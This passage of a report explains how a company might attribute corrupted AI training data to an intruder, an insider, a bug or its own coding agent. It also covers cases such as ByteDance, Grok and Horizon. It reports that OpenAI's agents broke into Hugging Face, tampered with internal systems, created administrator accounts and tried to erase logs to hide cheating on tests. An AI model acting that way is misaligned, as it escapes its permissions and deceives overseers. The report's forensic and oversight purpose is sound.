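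OpenAI's agents tampered with its internal systems too. In one run, they replaced a file in a store of software that other test jobs relied on, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had loaded the replacement. The incident shows that an agent can corrupt its developer's own systems while pursuing an unrelated goal, which in this case, according to both companies, was getting the answers to a test. So the invented company can't rule out its coding agent just because nobody told it to touch the merged data.

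### What makes an agent's act traceable

Like the invented company, OpenAI had a problem with shared logins, because many of its research jobs used one credential for the internal software store by design. The agents had also created their own accounts, including 22 administrator accounts that responders removed. An investigator who traces a change to an account should check that a person requested the account and that somebody approved it.

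To connect an agent's action to whoever ran it, a company needs records of several kinds:

1. A separate login for each run, which expires when the run ends. A log entry then leads to one run instead of to every agent that shares the account.
2. A record of how the run began, with the person or scheduled job that launched it, the instructions, the model version and the permissions. If one agent starts another, the new run's record should identify the run that started it.
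3. Every command the agent issued and every file, message or web page it read, with times and results. Outsiders can plant instructions in a web page or a file, and an agent may follow them.
4. The name of anyone who approved an action, and what the agent showed them when it asked.

The company has to store these records where the agent cannot write, preferably in a tamper-evident log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs to hide that they had cheated. The models often described these attempts explicitly in their written reasoning, so that reasoning is worth keeping too, although a company can't assume that an agent will always write down its plans.

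Records of single runs may still be too narrow. OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a shared store, and agents in a separate test later used material that earlier agents had left. An investigator who looked only at the last run would have seen an agent use a stolen key without learning where the key came from. The company therefore needs to be able to search all runs for the same file, message or credential.

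With these records, the invented company could check within minutes whether its agent had a run active at 03:10 and whether that run's log contains the merge. If both are true, the starting instructions and the material the agent read should show whether an engineer asked for the change, an outsider's planted text prompted it, or the agent made it without being asked. The company would still need to judge separately which of the six explanations that finding supports.

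Without them, the model's service logs are a useful substitute. An agent has to send a request to its language model before it can decide on a step, and the logs record when each request was sent. If the agent sent none around 03:10, it probably did not run the merge at that moment, but it could have written a script earlier and scheduled it for the night. Investigators should check the scheduled jobs on the agent's machine before ruling the agent out. Any engineer who could log in to that machine could also have run a command there, and the log would then show the agent's machine but not the engineer's name.

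If the company rules out the agent, the change could still have come from any of four engineers or an unknown number of people who may have copied the token. The ownership of the address, a laptop's records or an outside firm's records may identify the person. If they don't, the company can report that someone used the service account from an unfamiliar address, but it should not name anyone.

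## Weighing attack, sabotage and mistake against each other

The invented company knows that someone or something used a shared service account from an unfamiliar address at 03:10. It also has 120 bad files that first appear in the merged data. The files are not in the raw store, and the merge job's settings list no supplier's folder. Four of the six explanations remain: an intruder with a stolen token, sabotage by an insider, an internal error, and an unintended act by the coding agent. Most of the evidence fits all four, so investigators who already suspect one will easily find support for it.

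### Evidence that separates the explanations

Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book that grew out of articles for CIA analysts, describes a method for this problem. Analysts tend to choose the explanation that seems likeliest, look for evidence that supports it, and stop once they have some. The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* has them compare all the explanations at once, in eight steps:

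1. People with different backgrounds list every possible explanation, however remote.
2. They list the evidence for and against each one, including their own assumptions and anything that should have happened but did not.
3. They draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. They take one piece of evidence at a time and mark whether it fits each explanation.
4. They remove evidence that fits every explanation, and reword the explanations if necessary.
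5. They try to disprove each explanation. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it.
6. They check how the conclusion would change if the few most important pieces of evidence were wrong or fake.
7. They report how likely every explanation is, not only the first choice.
8. They write down in advance which later findings would change their minds.

Heuer compares evidence that fits every explanation to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness they have. Most of the invented company's evidence is like this. The assistant's insecure code, the 120 files and the use of the service account would look the same whether an intruder, an engineer or the agent was responsible. Only the trigger and the unfamiliar address help to distinguish between the four explanations.

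Missing evidence can also help distinguish a mistake from sabotage. If an engineer merged the files by mistake, there should be a ticket, a message or a colleague who knew about the job. Finding none counts against a mistake but not against sabotage, because a saboteur would avoid leaving such records. Heuer warns against rejecting an explanation merely because it is unproven, and gives the example of India's nuclear tests in 1998. US intelligence had seen no sign that India would test soon, but there would also have been no sign if India was hiding its preparations.

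Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 intelligence analysts. They found only mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and signs that it could add inconsistency and error. A company can still use the table to record its reasoning, so that a critic can find the exact entry they disagree with.

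Investigators should also expect to be surer of some answers than others. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, argue that uncertainty grows as an investigation moves from how an attack worked to who was responsible and why. Technical traces can show how an intruder got in, but they rarely reveal a motive. The invented company could be certain that the files caused the fault, fairly confident that somebody stole the token, and still guessing at the motive. It should state its confidence in each conclusion separately.

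### Signs of intent and signs of error

A working trigger is the strongest sign of intent in the invented case, because many files must pair the same comment with the same kind of insecure code. Accidents can produce this pattern too, as faulty grading did in OLMo 2, so reviewers should compare the 120 files. A script or an agent may have multiplied a single bad example if the files are near-copies of one template. If they come from unrelated programs and share only the comment and the flaw, somebody probably designed them.

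Concealment is also strong evidence, but its timing matters. Rid and Buchanan note that hiding one's tracks takes time and effort, so it can reveal intentions and fear of being caught. Rare steps, such as changing the timestamps in log files, reveal more than common ones, such as encrypting stolen data. Someone who reduces how long a log is kept before making a change was probably planning to hide the change, while someone who deletes the log afterwards may have just discovered an embarrassing mistake.

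Repetition alone does not show intent, because a broken script can make the same mistake every night for months. A problem that returns in a different form after engineers repair it is more suspicious, because a bug does not adapt to the repair.

Motive is weak evidence by itself. In any group of 300 people with access, several will have a grievance against the company, and several will happen to be online at 03:10. Asking who had the special knowledge the attack required narrows the group faster. Rid and Buchanan advise considering insider help more likely when an attack needed internal information that was hard to get, though they would not rule out insiders at the start of any investigation.

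The best sign of an error is a bug report that matches the damage, especially one filed before anyone knew about the corruption. Large companies have many open bugs, so the existence of one proves little. Engineers should rerun the faulty job and see whether the same 120 files appear. If they do, the bug is enough to explain the corruption, although somebody may have introduced it on purpose.

Random damage also suggests an error, because an attacker usually wants a particular result, while a faulty script might cut files short or mix up labels across every subject. But random damage could also come from a failed attack. Rid and Buchanan point out that intruders can cause damage they did not intend, or fail to cause the damage they wanted.

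People who make honest mistakes usually have no reason to hide what they are doing, so they use their own login, work at their normal hours and discuss the change with colleagues. A skilled saboteur can imitate this openness and make sabotage look like carelessness, as with the typo that disabled a protective feature in the xz library.

### Planted clues and claims of responsibility

Computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, failed shortly before the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. Display monitors and Wi-Fi stopped working, and visitors could not print their tickets. A program that researchers named Olympic Destroyer had spread from machine to machine, stealing passwords and destroying files, and its makers had planted evidence to implicate someone else.

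*OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, describes how researchers disagreed about who made the OlympicDestroyer malware. One company announced links to Chinese groups. Others noticed similarities to the Lazarus group, which researchers widely believe to be North Korean, while the *Washington Post* cited unnamed US officials who blamed Russian military spies.

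Kaspersky then found what looked like decisive proof in the Rich header, a hidden list that Microsoft's programming tools write into the programs they produce. The list records which tools built the program, so it can act as a fingerprint of the developer's computer. The header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched that of a known Lazarus program and no other file Kaspersky had ever seen.

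Some of the researchers doubted the match. North Korea had no obvious motive, and the sister of its leader, Kim Jong-un, attended the ceremony. Lazarus usually protected its programs with passwords of more than 30 characters, but this one used "123". The researchers therefore checked the header against the program itself and found that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Securelist reports that the header listed tools from Visual Studio 6, an old version of Microsoft's software, while the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces.

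A second copy of the component supported this conclusion. Its makers had apparently built it in a hurry, more than an hour after the attack on the hotels began, and had left its real header in place. In October 2020 a US grand jury charged six Russian military intelligence officers (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*). The indictment alleges that they made the code look like the work of Lazarus, according to a summary by the law firm behind Alston Privacy.

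Kaspersky exposed the forgery by comparing the header with other evidence that should have matched it. A company can check its own records the same way. Git, for instance, takes a commit's author name and time zone from the author's own computer. If a commit carries a foreign time zone but the company's server received it from an office laptop, somebody may have faked the time zone.

Heuer suggests noting in the table how easily someone could fake each piece of evidence. Working hours and language settings are among the easiest to fake, though Rid and Buchanan say that investigators rely on both. An unfamiliar network address is no harder to fake, because a VPN supplies one. The records of outside firms are among the hardest.

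Claims of responsibility can mislead investigators too. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) recounts that the Izz ad-Din al-Qassam Cyber Fighters said they had attacked several of the largest US banks. Researchers disagreed about whether they had, and a US senator blamed Iran. At Ubiquiti, an employee on the repair team posed as an outside hacker and demanded a ransom.

Even a true claim of responsibility may leave open whether an insider helped or who gave the orders. In August 2012 an attack disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and a group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed it. Rid and Buchanan find the claim credible but think an insider could have helped. They imagine Saudi investigators finding that the group consists of local Shia activists and assuming, without enough evidence, that Iran gave the orders.

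The invented company can test a claim by asking for a detail that it has not published, such as the name of one of the 120 files. It may need to publish the trigger comment so that customers can check their code, so it should hold back a different detail. A correct answer would show that the claimant has seen inside information, but the investigators have seen it too.

### The invented case in numbers

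Bayes' rule is a way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. For each explanation, the investigators estimate how likely they would be to see the evidence if that explanation were true, and multiply this by how likely the explanation seemed beforehand:

updated share = (starting share × chance of the evidence) ÷ (the sum of these products for all the explanations)

Every number in the table below is invented. The calculation treats the two clues as independent under each explanation, meaning that seeing one does not change the probability of the other.

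| Explanation | Starting share | Chance of a working trigger | Chance of the strange login | Product | Updated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal error | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.2% |
| Intrusion | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.096 | 80% |
| Insider sabotage | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.024 | 20% |
| AI agent | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.2% |

Mistake gets the highest starting probability because most AI incidents are unintentional. Investigators have to set the starting probabilities for attack, sabotage and mistake as if they did not yet know about the trigger, or they will count it as evidence twice.

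The trigger alone would cut the probability of a mistake from 50% to under 2%, because a mistake would rarely produce one. Intrusion and sabotage would produce a trigger equally often, so the ratio of intrusion to sabotage stays at four to three. The login is three times as likely under intrusion as under sabotage, so it raises the ratio to four to one.

The result depends heavily on how likely a saboteur is to fake a strange login. If investigators assume an insider would do so half the time, the chance of seeing one under sabotage rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability of intrusion then falls to about 61%, and the probability of sabotage rises to about 38%. This shift comes entirely from an assumption about how a saboteur would behave, which investigators cannot check against the logs.

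The result also depends on the assumption of independence. An intruder skilled enough to build a working trigger might also take care to connect from a familiar address. If that halves the probability of a login from an unfamiliar address under intrusion to 0.3, and the other figures in the table stay the same, the probability of intrusion is 66% and that of sabotage is 33%.

Investigators can also use the calculation to choose what evidence to look for next. Suppose they examine the four engineers' laptops for malware that steals tokens. They judge that they would find some 70% of the time after an intrusion, but only 5% of the time otherwise. If the current probabilities are 61% for intrusion and 38% for sabotage, finding malware would raise intrusion to about 96%, and finding none would raise sabotage to about 66%. Because either result would change the probabilities so much, this test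 is more useful than another week spent on the 120 files.

Such figures can look more exact than they are. Rid and Buchanan warn that when people try to put security problems into formulas, "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight." The investigators should try several plausible sets of numbers and report the range. Here every set makes error and the agent very unlikely, but none is enough to decide between intrusion and sabotage before the laptops are checked.

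### How sure to be before acting

How sure the company needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose it judges that replacing an access token unnecessarily would waste one day's work, while leaving an intruder with a working token would do as much harm as losing 50 days' work. It should replace the token if the chance of an intruder is above 1 ÷ (1 + 50), or about 2%. If it considers dismissing an innocent engineer nine times as bad as keeping a guilty one, it should be more than 90% sure of an engineer's guilt before dismissing them.

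| Action | What the company should be sure of | Rough confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the shared token and give every holder a new login | Someone may have misused the token | A few per cent |
| Dismiss an employee for sabotage | This person made the change and meant to do harm | 90% or more |
| Sue | The same, and the company can prove it and its losses with records that it can show a court | 90% or more |
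| Accuse someone in public | The same, and no innocent explanation has survived a serious attempt to find one | Close to certainty |

These percentages are rules of thumb, and the courts apply their own tests of intent. The percentages also apply to one person, whereas the calculation above gives the probability of an explanation. A 38% chance of sabotage, spread evenly over four engineers, is less than 10% each, and lower still if other people had copied the token. Even if the company were certain of sabotage, it would have only a 25% chance of choosing the right engineer at random.

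The company can revoke the token from everyone at once without accusing anybody. If it suspends one engineer's access, colleagues will notice, so it needs a reason that applies to that engineer in particular. It can also discipline an engineer for something the records do prove, such as pasting the token into a chat against company rules, without deciding who used the token at 03:10.

A public accusation is the hardest step to undo, and a company can usually put it off. Knowing who was responsible does not oblige anyone to announce it. Egloff's *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* treats the question of when governments should publicly accuse an attacker as a problem in its own right.

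Heuer observes that "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 85%, so a manager reading an internal report may think a claim is nearly certain when its writer meant it was only slightly more likely than not. Investigators can avoid this by writing the range next to the word, as in "an intrusion is likely (60% to 80%)".

### The ByteDance case

The best-documented public allegation that an insider sabotaged AI training is by ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, against a doctoral student who worked there as an intern. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's account that he tampered with code in a model training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed him in August.

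The case became widely known in October, when a report about it spread on the messaging service WeChat. Rumours claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 specialised training chips and had cost millions of dollars. Some said he had used malware connected with Hugging Face, as Lv reports in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*.

On 19 October, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered" with model training, but TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that it called the claims about chips and losses exaggerated. The company said the interference had not affected its online services or other commercial projects, and it denied a figure of more than $10 million in damage. The intern had worked on the advertising technology team and had no experience with the company's AI Lab, according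 to Net Influencer's *ByteDance Reveals Truth Behind Viral AI Sabotage Claims*, which cites the BBC. On 21 October, Rogelberg's *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (2024) still gave $10 million as a fact in its headline.

In late November Chinese media reported that ByteDance had sued a former intern in the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing, which had accepted the case. ByteDance accuses him of deliberately writing and modifying code to attack its internal model training, according to Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training*. It wants 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan for expenses and a public apology. Lawsuits between companies and employees are common in China, but a claim this large against an intern is unusual, according to The Star's *ByteDance seeks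 US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024).

ByteDance is claiming about a ninth of the rumoured $10 million. The claim does not necessarily contradict the company's statement that its commercial projects were unharmed, because failed training runs in a research project also waste chips and staff time. ByteDance alleges that he disrupted training, which is a different offence from planting a hidden behaviour in a finished model. A company would normally notice failing runs much sooner than it would notice a backdoor.

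If the company's account is accurate, two months of interference would be hard to explain as a single mistake. The alleged grievance over computing power is weaker evidence, because many researchers in a large company want more than they get. Outsiders cannot judge whether a bug, a colleague or a stolen login could explain the same events, because the press reports describe the accusation but not the logs or code behind it.

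ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). The former intern did not immediately answer emails from Reuters, and he seems to have made no easily available public statement about the accusation. The published account therefore comes almost entirely from the company suing him. Shenzhen Daily's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins top AI paper award* (2024) reports that a paper on image generation, of which he was the first author, won an award in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. ByteDance's commercial technology department had published the paper with Peking University. The award has no bearing on whether he tampered with the code. Two years after the court accepted the case, no judgment appears to be public, so the accusation remains unproven.

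## Running the investigation inside a large company

In the hypothetical case, no team has all the evidence that could distinguish an outside intruder from an internal saboteur. The security team can examine the four engineers' laptops, the cloud provider knows which machine had which address, and engineering managers know who asked for the shared token. A large company has more skilled investigators than a small one, but it also has more people who could have made the change and more managers with a stake in what the investigators find.

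### Records spread across teams and firms

The table shows how the invented company's records might be spread. The retention periods are invented too.

| Record | Who holds it | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Output of each pipeline stage | Data team | Until the next release |
| Checkpoints and job settings | Training team | 1 year |
| Logins and file access | Security team | 90 days |
| Addresses given to rented machines | Cloud provider | 30 days |
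| Requests the coding agent sent to its model | Team that runs the models | 30 days |
| Door records | Building management firm | 60 days |
| Labelling contractors' logins | The contractor | Whatever the contract requires |
| Leave, complaints and resignations | Personnel team | Several years |
| Earlier legal disputes and supplier contracts | Legal team | Several years |

If the bad merge ran 45 days before anyone noticed the fault, records from that day that were kept for only 30 days are already gone. Investigators can still see an incriminating login from an unfamiliar address at 03:10, but they can't check whether the company's own agent was running on a machine with that address, which could clear the suspect. The company should therefore list every relevant record, with its holder and expiry date, on the first day.

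Unless the contract gives the company a right to the logs, a contractor or cloud provider may consult its own lawyers while they expire.

Teams can also misread each other's records. An unscheduled merge in the middle of the night looks like an intrusion to a security analyst, but a data engineer may know that the merge job had failed that evening and that somebody restarted it.

OpenAI had early warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that an internal team noticed around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, that models under test had reached the open internet. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded faster to some early signals. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, people familiar with the company's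 procedures told Reuters that its tests produced so much data that staff sometimes struggled to keep up.

### Who leads and who stays out

The person leading the investigation should not be responsible for the pipeline's data, training or security, because each of those teams would look better under some explanations than others. The company's chief lawyer could lead it with an outside law firm and an engineer from an unrelated part of the business, and report to a committee of the board.

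At Ubiquiti, the thief joined the team repairing the damage, so a company needs a rule for keeping people off the investigation. A sensible rule is that nobody handles evidence they could have changed. In the invented case, this excludes the four engineers who held the token, the managers who approved it and the administrators of the access log. These people also know the most about how the merge job works, so investigators should interview them as witnesses without showing them the evidence, and check their answers against the records.

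If hundreds of employees could read the token, excluding them all from the inquiry might leave nobody who understands the pipeline. The company can instead exclude people only from particular records and have two people who report to different managers handle each one.

Investigators may be suspects too, since a security team usually has the access a saboteur would want. An outside forensic firm can take its own copy of the logs before the internal team starts work, and repeat the most important searches without seeing the internal team's results. If the firm's copy differs from the company's, somebody has changed one of them. The company should also log every search investigators run.

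If the suspects include senior executives, independent members of the board should hire a separate law firm, set the scope of the investigation and receive the findings directly. An executive could be involved without having touched the pipeline, for example by telling an engineer to add a data source without the usual review. Investigators should therefore ask whether anybody verbally approved a change that appears unauthorised.

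OpenAI has agreed to a reporting route of this kind with a nonprofit research lab that is assessing its alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab's complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the lab can raise concerns with that committee directly.

### Learning from errors while looking for a saboteur

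Engineers usually study failures in a blame-free review, where they ask how the system allowed a mistake and don't punish the person who made it. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), which helped popularise the practice, tells reviewers to assume that everyone involved had good intentions. A sabotage inquiry cannot start from that assumption. It also has to be confidential, while a blame-free review works best when many colleagues take part.

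The company needs an inquiry as well as a blame-free review, because a saboteur in the review can describe the change as a slip and be thanked for their honesty. It shouldn't rely on the inquiry alone, since people who made innocent mistakes will hide them. Using what someone said in the review to dismiss them would solve that case but make people less willing to speak openly in later reviews.

US aviation has used a compromise since 1976. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. If they file within ten days, the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional breach. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department.

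The invented company can separate the two processes in a similar way:

1. The confidential inquiry starts first and copies the evidence.
2. The review then examines weaknesses that need fixing whoever was responsible, such as the shared token and a merge job that accepted files without checking their hashes. It doesn't discuss who was online at 03:10.
3. Different people run the two processes and keep separate files. Before anyone gives an account, they learn which process it is for.
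4. A written rule sets out when the review must refer something to the inquiry. Signs of concealment qualify, but a confession of carelessness does not.

The promise not to punish can also help the inquiry. Suppose the company promises not to discipline anyone who admits within a week to copying the token into a script or chat message. Each admission identifies another place a thief could have taken it from. If investigators later find an undeclared copy on someone's laptop, it is more suspicious, although people do forget what they have pasted. In exchange, the company gives up the chance to punish some rule-breaking.

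### Incentives to prefer one answer

Blaming an outsider lets the company present itself as a victim. Blaming one employee lets managers close the matter by firing that person, and blaming a bug avoids any talk of crime. Teams also have preferences, since a security team would rather not find an intrusion it missed, and a data team would rather not find that its filter had been broken for months.

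Admitting that its own AI agent was responsible can expose a company to legal action. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, four months after the company admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

An explanation that the AI company xAI gave in 2025 illustrates how a company can assign responsibility through its choice of words. In May 2025 its chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI announced that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, bypassing its review process. It did not name the person or give a motive.

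In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed a code update that had been live for 16 hours. By its account, the update brought back old instructions that made Grok copy the tone and views of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. One instruction was not to be afraid of offending people who were "politically correct".

In both cases, the fault xAI described was in text or code that affected the model while it was answering users, not in training data, so the company could find it within days and test the explanation by removing it. Somebody at xAI wrote both sets of instructions, but the company presented one case as a person's misconduct and the other as a software fault. Outsiders can't tell whether that distinction was fair, because xAI published no access logs or approval records for either change.

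xAI had already blamed an employee for an earlier change to Grok's prompt, but that did not prevent the May incident. In February 2025, an xAI co-founder said the employee, who had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture, had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI promised checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review only after the May incident. It also began publishing Grok's prompts, which let outsiders see in July that the company had recently added and then removed a line encouraging "politically incorrect" claims.

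A company can make its explanation easier to trust by publishing which alternatives it tested and how, without naming anyone. In the invented case, it could report that the bad files first appeared at the merge step and that it checked for a broken filter, a stolen token and a run by its own agent.

### Software faults blamed on people: the Post Office Horizon scandal

The leading case of a large organisation blaming people for software faults is the British Post Office's. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office treated these as missing money and demanded repayment from the mostly self-employed subpostmasters who ran the affected branches, or prosecuted them.

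Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. The chair of the public inquiry, Sir Wyn Williams, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result and that about 10,000 were eligible for compensation.

A group of 555 claimants won a High Court judgment in December 2019. The judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

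The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and often the prosecutor. In 2012 it hired outside forensic accountants, Second Sight, who reported on faults in the software in 2013. The Post Office ended their contract in 2015. Subpostmasters who called its helpline often heard that nobody else had the problem, so they could not see a pattern that the Post Office could have found by comparing cases.

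English law made the shortfalls hard to challenge. Until 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Defendants without access to the software could rarely produce such evidence. The presumption still applied in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforming it.

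The access log that points to the invented company's service account is also produced by software. Investigators can test it by logging in from known addresses at known times and checking what it records. They can also look for similar merges on nights when all four engineers were demonstrably elsewhere. If the company accuses an engineer, it should let the engineer's expert examine the log and the system that produced it.

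### Outside investigators and embedded assessors

Outsiders are less likely than employees to be suspects, but they depend on the company for access. When OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine the Hugging Face incident, it restricted the review to the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The incident had lasted about two months.

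*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes the conditions of a review of an incident involving OpenAI's agents. Three researchers, one of them from the nonprofit Redwood Research, could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They learned how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. The review did not cover the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems, which Redwood's chief executive argued was probably more important for judging the incident's severity.

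OpenAI gave the three researchers more than 1,000 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI models to read them. METR's chief scientist called that analysis "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the models. A company that uses AI to sort evidence about its own coding agent should expect the same weakness and have people read the most important passages. The researchers still produced a 91-page report, the most detailed public account of the week it covers.

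Since then, AI companies have begun to let outsiders work inside them as embedded assessors. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems and offices, with exclusions such as the design of its models. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

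| Condition | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time inside | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Whether models try to undermine human control | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Main limits | OpenAI approves in advance which employees it can interview | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
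| Publication | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential details, and Apollo can describe the effect | The same, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent when the company controls so much of what assessors examine. It contrasts the assessment's terms with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal chat. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

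The missing chat would matter a great deal in a sabotage inquiry, because an investigator might use it to find the colleague who knew about an innocent merge. Another of Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, would also matter. Under it, Apollo cannot publish information from talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee who suspects a manager could tell Apollo, but Apollo could not make the suspicion public unless one of those conditions was met.

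These assessors study how models behave and how well safeguards work, so they cannot replace a forensic firm that traces one change. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises what METR thinks an outside investigation of a serious incident needs, including being able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. For the invented company, that means access to the 120 files, the checkpoints and the stage outputs. The outside team should also be able to extend the period it investigates, because an intruder may have arrived months before the merge.

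Some secrecy is reasonable. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers send regulators the details of their defences against insiders in a confidential annex, because publishing those details would help the next malicious insider.

### When a forensic report loses legal privilege

Legal privilege lets a company withhold some documents from its opponents in a lawsuit. In the US, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and the work-product doctrine protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Companies often have their lawyers hire the forensic firm after a breach so that its report will be protected, but three federal trial courts have ordered companies to hand over such reports.

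| Case | Why the court refused protection |
|---|---|
| Capital One, a bank (Virginia, 2020) | It already had a contract with the security firm Mandiant for much the same work. It gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant. |
| Clark Hill, a law firm (Washington, D.C., 2021) | It said that a separate investigation had served its ordinary business needs, but could not show that this had produced any findings of its own. It shared the lawyers' report with managers, IT staff and the FBI. |
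| Rutter's, a chain of convenience stores (Pennsylvania, 2021) | Its contract with the investigators, Kroll, was to find out whether a breach had occurred. A company witness said that it was not expecting a lawsuit at the time. |

In each case the court concluded that the company would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit. In 2015, a Minnesota court protected much of the retailer Target's material because Target had run an ordinary investigation alongside a separate one for its lawyers. The Clark Hill ruling shows that both investigations have to be real. None of these decisions binds other courts, but they are a reason for the invented company to have one team write what engineers need to repair the pipeline and another advise the lawyers.

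Privilege never hides the underlying facts. An opponent can still demand the access logs and question the engineers, whatever happens to the report.

Trying to keep an investigation legally privileged can also damage it. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that lawyers often discourage forensic firms from writing down their findings or recommending improvements. A company that follows such advice may keep an embarrassing document out of court but be unable to explain a year later why it dismissed someone.

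### Accused employees and whistleblowers

Before interviewing an employee in the US, a company's lawyer should explain that they represent the company. Lawyers call this an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case. The company owns the privilege over the conversation and can later give its contents to prosecutors. An engineer who has not understood the warning may speak as if to their own lawyer.

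In most US states, an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. In Britain, an employer who dismisses an established employee for misconduct needs an honest belief in the person's guilt, reasonable grounds for that belief and a reasonable investigation. Those are good rules for a US company too. It should write down the allegation, show the employee the evidence it can safely disclose, and have someone outside the inquiry hear the reply.

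Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for reasons that are disputed. A month earlier, the news site The Information had reported on the design of OpenAI's Astra model, and the company had begun investigating the leak. According to Hindustan Times, security staff asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them used disappearing messages on Signal with an outside researcher.

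OpenAI defended the dismissals on 9 October in a statement reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). It said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied that the decisions were about raising safety concerns. It published no details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

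The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they received no written explanation. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. He says talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him verbally that the problem was how he had done it. He believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. The outside researcher whom investigators suspected of the leak denies being the source.

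Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, had opened one message by mistake and had reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, which makes it harder for outsiders to understand why Wang was dismissed.

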